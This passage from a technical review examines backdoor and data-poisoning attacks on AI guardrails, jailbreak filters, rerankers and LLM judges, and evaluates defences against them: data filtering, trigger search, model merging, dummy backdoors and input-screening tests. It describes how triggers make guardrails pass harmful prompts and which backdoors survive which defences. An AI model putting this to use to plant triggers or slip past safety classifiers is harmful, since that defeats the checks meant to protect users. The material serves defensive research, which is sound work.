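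There is little evidence on how often annotators abuse their position. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of web poisoning. Outsiders often can't judge the risk for a particular product either. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, did not disclose where its annotators came from when Fortune (2019) reported on bias in the tool.

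An attacker who publishes model weights for download has full control of the training, so the number of poisoned examples no longer matters. Tong and colleagues group this setting with internal sabotage and call it severe but impractical. That seems too reassuring for guardrails and rerankers, which developers routinely download ready-made. The attacker's main difficulty is getting people to choose an unfamiliar publisher's model over one from Meta or Alibaba.

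User reports require the least access of all these routes. Attackers can't choose the labels, but they don't need to if they want a jailbreak filter to block harmless requests, because the developer already labels the reports "unsafe". Huang and colleagues needed 18 submissions, but these were 6% of the reports for one type of jailbreak, so a filter trained on thousands of honest reports of that type would be harder to poison.

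## Detecting and removing a backdoor

A developer can look for poisoned examples before training, search or repair the finished model, or check each input as it arrives. The choice depends on what the developer has access to. Someone who downloads a guardrail gets the weights but seldom the training data, and someone who uses one through a paid service sees only the inputs and the verdicts. Researchers have tested most of the newer defences on chatbots or image classifiers, so we can often only guess how well they would protect a guardrail or a reranker.

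### Cleaning the training data

A trigger word that appears with only one label can be detected statistically. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested Z-Defense, a filter that finds phrases associated unusually often with one label and deletes the training examples containing them. They used BERT, fine-tuned on about 12,000 posts to recognise offensive language, a task similar to a guardrail's. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the model passed 99.7% of offensive posts containing the rare trigger words. Filtering reduced this to 31.5%, close to the 33.3% for a model trained on clean data. The filter failed against an attack that replaced words with synonyms, and 94.4% of those posts still passed.

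Z-Defense requires the whole training set, and it works only if the poisoned examples share a phrase. The second requirement is a problem for the backdoor that Huang and colleagues planted in a jailbreak filter, because its poisoned examples are texts from which the attacker had removed the trigger. Deleting every example that contains the trigger would remove clean texts and leave the poisoned ones in the training set. It might still weaken the backdoor, since the model would no longer be trained on safe text that contains the trigger.

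Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few training examples that an expert has already examined, by default 20 clean ones and 2 poisoned ones. A separate model turns every example into a list of numbers $z$. The estimated probability that example *i* is poisoned is then

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

where *j* runs over the examined examples, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned one and 0 for a clean one, and *τ* controls how much the closest matches count. An example equally similar to all 22 gets 2/22, or 9%. The method deletes examples that reach 50%. With *τ* at 13, a value from one of the paper's tests, an example gets there if its similarity to the two poisoned examples is about 0.18 higher than its similarity to the clean ones.

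The main test used 50,000 small photographs, 500 of them poisoned but correctly labelled. Against attacks on a single chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and discarded no more than 2% of the data. The attacks' success rates fell from up to 100% to at most 5%. Backdoors were harder to remove. Success rates for four of them fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

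The figure of 22 examples understates the work. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake has to examine about 200 random examples to find two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. At that rate, an annotator would have to examine about 1,400 examples. The developer of a jailbreak filter might find the first poisoned examples more easily, because a screening model like the one Huang and colleagues tested alongside their injection-resistant model would supply the ones it had caught.

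The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, the method discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of a few hundred. A guardrail has only two labels, but 20 examples would probably not represent the many kinds of harmless text. SAGE has been tested only on image classifiers, and Han and colleagues say other kinds of data would need separate evaluation.

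### Searching the weights for a trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen* to test whether an auditor could find the trigger from the model alone. The auditor knows what misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Some of the models did a guardrail's task, answering "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger made them call harmful prompts safe.

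The most successful method was a simple look-up. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, inserted each token into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the attacker's output. *WeDef* (2022) describes an earlier version from Kurita and colleagues, which inserts one word at a time into 100 harmless texts and treats the word as a trigger if the model then misclassifies more than 90% of them.

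The table shows the results for the models acting as guardrails, with the strongest backdoor for each.

| Model | Harmful prompts passed without the trigger | Harmful prompts passed with the trigger | Result of the look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 100% | Trigger stood out |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 100% | Trigger came first, but 97% of random tokens also worked |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% | 100% | Trigger came 23rd |
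| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 15% | Backdoor had hardly formed |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 70% | Trigger stood out |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 96% | Trigger stood out |

Across all kinds of attack, the look-up ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. In OLMo-3-7B, the trigger worked on every harmful prompt, but 22 other tokens ranked higher. This is a counterexample to the claim in the paper's abstract that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works.

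The Qwen3-4B result probably comes from the training data, which contained each harmful prompt twice, once with the trigger and the label "safe" and once without it and the label "unsafe". A model can fit both examples by treating any extra token in that position as the trigger. An auditor could not tell from the look-up which token the attacker had chosen, but would learn that almost any extra token defeats the guardrail, which is more useful to know. Hughes and colleagues similarly say that if a model is easy to jailbreak in general, that is a warning sign even if nobody finds the trigger.

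The test was easier than a real audit because the list always included the real trigger, and the researchers inserted it in the same position as in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token only 19% of the time. Trying every token on 150 prompts takes about 19 million verdicts, which is feasible for a small guardrail that answers in one word. Searching single tokens can't find a trigger that is a writing style, and it may miss a multi-word phrase. However, text similar to the trigger sometimes activates the backdoor too. One model with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama".

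Methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found one and instead produced strings that work as ordinary jailbreaks. To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Triggers weakened this link, but most of the other effective strings did not. The researchers describe the measurement for backdoors that affect refusals or the tone of an answer, so it is unclear whether it would help with a guardrail.

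*ToxScreen* contains no rerankers, but the look-up should suit them. BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens, so an auditor could add each one to some irrelevant passages and see which tokens raise the passages' scores. In the reranker that Tong and colleagues poisoned, "cf" should stand out. The test would probably also produce a few false hits, because some words, such as "tornadoes", happen to raise scores even in BERT rerankers trained on clean data.

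### Repairing the model without the trigger

An auditor who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. Tong and colleagues tried three repairs on their judge, which scores single answers from 1 to 5. An attacker with full control of the training data had poisoned the judge, using a rare word as the trigger.

| Repair | Marked answers given the top score | Average score of marked answers | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on unmarked answers |
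|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
| Further fine-tuning | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Model merging | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |

Before poisoning, the average score was 1.51 and the agreement was 42.5%.

The first repair adds five graded answers, with reasons for the grades, to the judge's prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor stays in the model and the examples can only counteract it. Against the weakest attacker, who controlled only the text, the examples raised the share of top scores from 1.25% to 12.5%. The method also requires a model that can learn from examples in its prompt, which a BERT reranker can't do.

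Further fine-tuning on clean data relies on forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what its later training does not use. The 6.25% figure overstates how well this worked. Answers containing the trigger still scored 2.79 on average, compared with 1.51 before the attack, so the trigger was adding more than a point to an answer's score.

Fine-tuning was much less effective in other experiments. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 2 model on 128 clean examples, and a rare word still made it answer rudely 80.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before. This is consistent with the toy guardrail, in which clean examples don't change the trigger's weight. In a real network, some of the trigger's effect may fade, and how much will depend on the training settings and the amount of clean data.

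### What averaging does to a backdoor

Model merging averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Tong and colleagues set *α* to 0.5 and merged the judge that scores single answers with their judge that compares two. Developers already merge such judges to get one model that does both tasks, so the defence adds almost no work. It requires only a second model with the same base, not clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

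The argument for merging models is that averaging their weights dilutes the backdoor. Suppose two toy guardrails both give a toxic comment a score of +4 for its ordinary words. One has learned a weight of −6 for a trigger, and the other was trained without the trigger and gives it 0. The merged model still scores the words at +4, because both models learned to recognise toxicity, but the trigger counts for −3. The comment scores +1 and the guardrail blocks it.

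A stronger backdoor can survive merging with one clean model. If the trigger's weight is −12, the merge reduces it to −6, and the comment passes with a score of −2. Merging with five clean models reduces the weight to −2, and the guardrail blocks the comment at +2. Arora and colleagues, who first proposed merging as a defence, found the same pattern in a classifier of film reviews. A rare-word attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, 59.3% after merging with one clean model, and 12.7% after merging with a clean model and four others that had different backdoors.

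The models being averaged must not share the trigger. If both toy guardrails give it −6, so does their average. The result for the judges is therefore somewhat surprising, because Tong and colleagues had poisoned both, apparently with the same rare word. The difference between the judges' tasks may explain it. One had learned to write a top score and the other to name a winner, so the two backdoors may have changed different weights, and averaging could weaken each.

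Tong and colleagues explain the dilution by how the model represents text internally. In a backdoored model, texts with the trigger form a tight cluster that controls the decision, and the cluster disperses as the poisoned model's share of the average falls. They take this explanation from *BadMerging* (2024), which describes backdoor attacks against merged models. Such attacks are a reason not to treat merging as a general cure.

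Tong and colleagues write in their abstract that merging brings attack success to near 0%. This is true for the judge that evaluates single answers but not for the one that compares two answers.

| Attacker's control over the pairwise judge's training data | Wins before poisoning | Wins after poisoning | Wins after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 18.8% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Text and labels | 27.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
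| Text, labels and choice of examples | 22.5% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

In the last row, merging undid only half of the rise that poisoning caused. In the first row, merging increased the attacker's wins from 25 to 37 out of 80 test prompts. That increase is about two standard errors, so it may partly be chance. Worked examples in the prompt did even less than merging against the strongest attack, which still won 93.8% of the time.

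Tong and colleagues report no defence results for their guardrail or their reranker. The closest evidence for a guardrail comes from Arora and colleagues' test on the classifier of offensive posts. Merging six models, five of them with different backdoors, cut the success rate of the rare-word attack from 99.7% to 38.5%, without reducing accuracy on clean posts. Little of the backdoor was left, since an unpoisoned model passed 33.3% of the same posts. To repeat this, a developer would need several guardrails with the same base model and labels. Merging should also be possible with BERT rerankers, many of which share a base model, but neither study tried it.

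### Planting a second backdoor on purpose

If clean examples barely affect the trigger's weight, training on them alone won't remove the backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They expect this to remove the unknown backdoor too if both work the same way inside the network.

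Researchers recorded the average change in a model's activations when a trigger is added to a prompt. They compared these changes for different triggers that all made a chatbot answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two rare strings, caused changes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a rare string and a writing style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may be because the answers were alike.

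The repair takes two rounds of fine-tuning. The first trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the known trigger, paired with harmful answers, and on ordinary refusals to keep it from becoming unsafe in general. The second teaches the model to refuse requests that contain the same trigger. The table shows the share of 99 harmful requests containing the attacker's trigger that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse.

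| Attacker's trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The known trigger was a single invented word in all three cases, so the method worked even when the attacker's trigger was of a different type. The model's helpfulness score on general questions did not fall. The researchers did not report how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, which for a guardrail would be the false positive rate.

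The defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. A guardrail developer can easily meet this requirement, since an attacker can only want harmful text to pass or harmless text to be blocked, and the developer could plant a dummy for each. A reranker's backdoor likewise can only raise or lower a passage's score. But Iwahana and colleagues tested only models that write text, and did not test an attacker who knows about the defence.

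Kim and Lee's method does not require knowing the attacker's aim. They plant four triggers that make the model write meaningless strings of words, then train it on 128 clean examples while penalising the meaningless output. A rare word that had made Llama 2 rude 83.5% of the time did so only 0.9% of the time afterwards. It is unclear why meaningless output works here when Iwahana and colleagues found that a mismatched dummy did not. One difference that may matter is that Kim and Lee put their triggers into the original training data, so the developer has to act before knowing whether there is a backdoor. The repair also reduced the share of ordinary instructions that a poisoned Qwen3-8B followed properly, from 84.9% to 81.2%. These experiments, too, covered only models that write text.

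*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without retraining the model. The method identifies a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to the backdoor and edits the weights so that the model no longer produces it. This direction overlaps with the ones a chatbot uses to refuse harmful requests, so the method protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor. A developer applying it to a guardrail would have to protect whatever directions distinguish safe from unsafe text.

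### Looking for triggers in each input

A developer who can neither retrain nor repair a model can still inspect what goes into it. ONION, a test from 2020, looks for words that don't belong. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to compute the perplexity of a text, and then computes it again with each word left out. The suspicion score of word *i* is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ the perplexity without that word. A nonsense word makes a sentence much less predictable, so leaving it out gives a large $f_i$. The test flags the word if the score exceeds a threshold.

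Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) measures how abruptly the suspected model's activations change at each word and adds up the changes for that word over many texts. The words with the highest totals become suspects. BKI therefore needs access to the suspected model's activations, while ONION needs only the text and a second language model.

Both methods originally deleted suspicious words. In an appendix, Tong and colleagues used them to flag whole inputs to the poisoned judge. They also had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model check whether the judge's written reasons matched its score. These are the rates for the rare-word trigger:

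| Test | Inputs with the trigger that it flagged | Clean inputs that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 93.75% | 82.5% |
| BKI | 0% | 20% |
| Reasons compared with the score | 26.25% | 77.5% |

ONION flagged 93.75% of inputs containing the trigger, but it also flagged 82.5% of clean inputs. If one input in a hundred contained the trigger, only about 1.1% of ONION's alarms would be correct, compared with 1% for inputs picked at random. BKI and the comparison of reasons did worse than random, because they flagged a larger share of clean inputs than of triggered ones.

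The length of the inputs may explain much of ONION's false alarm rate. Suppose that 1% of ordinary words exceed the threshold. A clean text of *n* words then sets off an alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is 28% for a 32-word comment and 82.5% for an answer of about 173 words. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the developer needs data to choose it. In *WeDef*, the researchers set ONION's threshold with correctly labelled examples that they had kept back for the purpose.

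ONION has also had mixed results on text classifiers, where it deletes suspicious words as its designers intended. In Arora and colleagues' test on offensive posts, it lowered the rare-word attack's success rate only from 99.7% to 74.2%, and it did nothing against an inserted sentence, whose words all fit together. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that after ONION cleaned the inputs to a news-topic classifier, one attack succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, while two others still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

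A test called DAN did much better on the offensive posts. It compares the classifier's internal representation of each input with those of clean examples and rejects inputs that differ too much. With DAN, the rare-word attack succeeded 2.8% of the time, and the average success rate over five attacks fell from 96.8% to 27.2%. The synonym attack still succeeded 75% of the time. DAN needs clean examples and access to the model's internals, but its results show that input tests may still be useful for a guardrail despite the poor results for the judge.

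### Is it unfair to alter an input?

Tong and colleagues also prefer model merging because defences that paraphrase an answer or swap its words change what the judge has to grade, which includes style as well as content. Honest users might then get worse scores because of a defence meant to stop attackers. Tong and colleagues also consider it potentially unethical to flag harmless inputs as malicious.

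The objection to altering inputs applies only if the judge grades the altered text. A detector can work on a copy and leave the original unchanged, which is how Tong and colleagues used ONION and BKI. STRIP and RAP also work on copies. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes STRIP, which makes several altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's output varies, because a trigger tends to keep the output fixed. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, which adds a specially trained word that lowers the model's confidence in its verdict on clean text but has little effect when a trigger is present.

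The concern about false alarms is harder to answer. A developer who rejected every input that ONION flagged would turn away more than four in five honest users, whether or not the test had used a copy. Sending flagged inputs to a second model or a human reviewer would be fairer, but that model or reviewer would have to check most inputs.

The objection to altering text is weaker for a guardrail, because a guardrail returns a label rather than a grade for style. A developer could run the guardrail on copies of the input, each with one word missing. In the toy model, the toxic comment scores +4 for its words and −2 with the trigger, so the copy without the trigger would jump back to +4 and reveal which word is the trigger. Deleting one word from a comment without a trigger will rarely change the score that much. If the user's text passes, it reaches the main model unchanged. The check requires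 one extra run per word, or 32 for a comment of average length in the toxicity experiments, so a developer might reserve it for inputs flagged by a test that needs less computation. A search system could also score a shortened copy of a passage and show the language model the original.

### Using a reranker as a detector

Moradi and colleagues train a detector on a reranker's activations to find planted passages. They use multi-instance learning, in which a model learns from labels on whole groups of items and also works out which item in a group is responsible for the label. Here, each group is a set of retrieved passages. When the detector finds a poisoned set, the system replaces the suspicious passages before the language model answers.

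On three question-answering datasets, including MS MARCO, the detector recognised more than 85% of poisoned sets, with very few false alarms, and located more than 88% of the planted chunks. The defence cut attack success by an average of 88.74%. To build it, a developer needs access to the reranker's activations and examples of poisoned and clean sets. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no training. It slightly perturbs the retriever for each query-passage pair and lowers the rank of passages whose gradients are unstable.

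Both defences deal with poisoned corpora, not poisoned models. Moradi and colleagues tested their detector with different rerankers, but none was backdoored. A backdoored reranker might produce the same activations for a marked passage as for a relevant one, and the detector would then miss it. Alternatively, the trigger might cause an unusual activation pattern, which a detector could learn to recognise if its training set contained marked passages. The developer would have to know the trigger to collect those passages.
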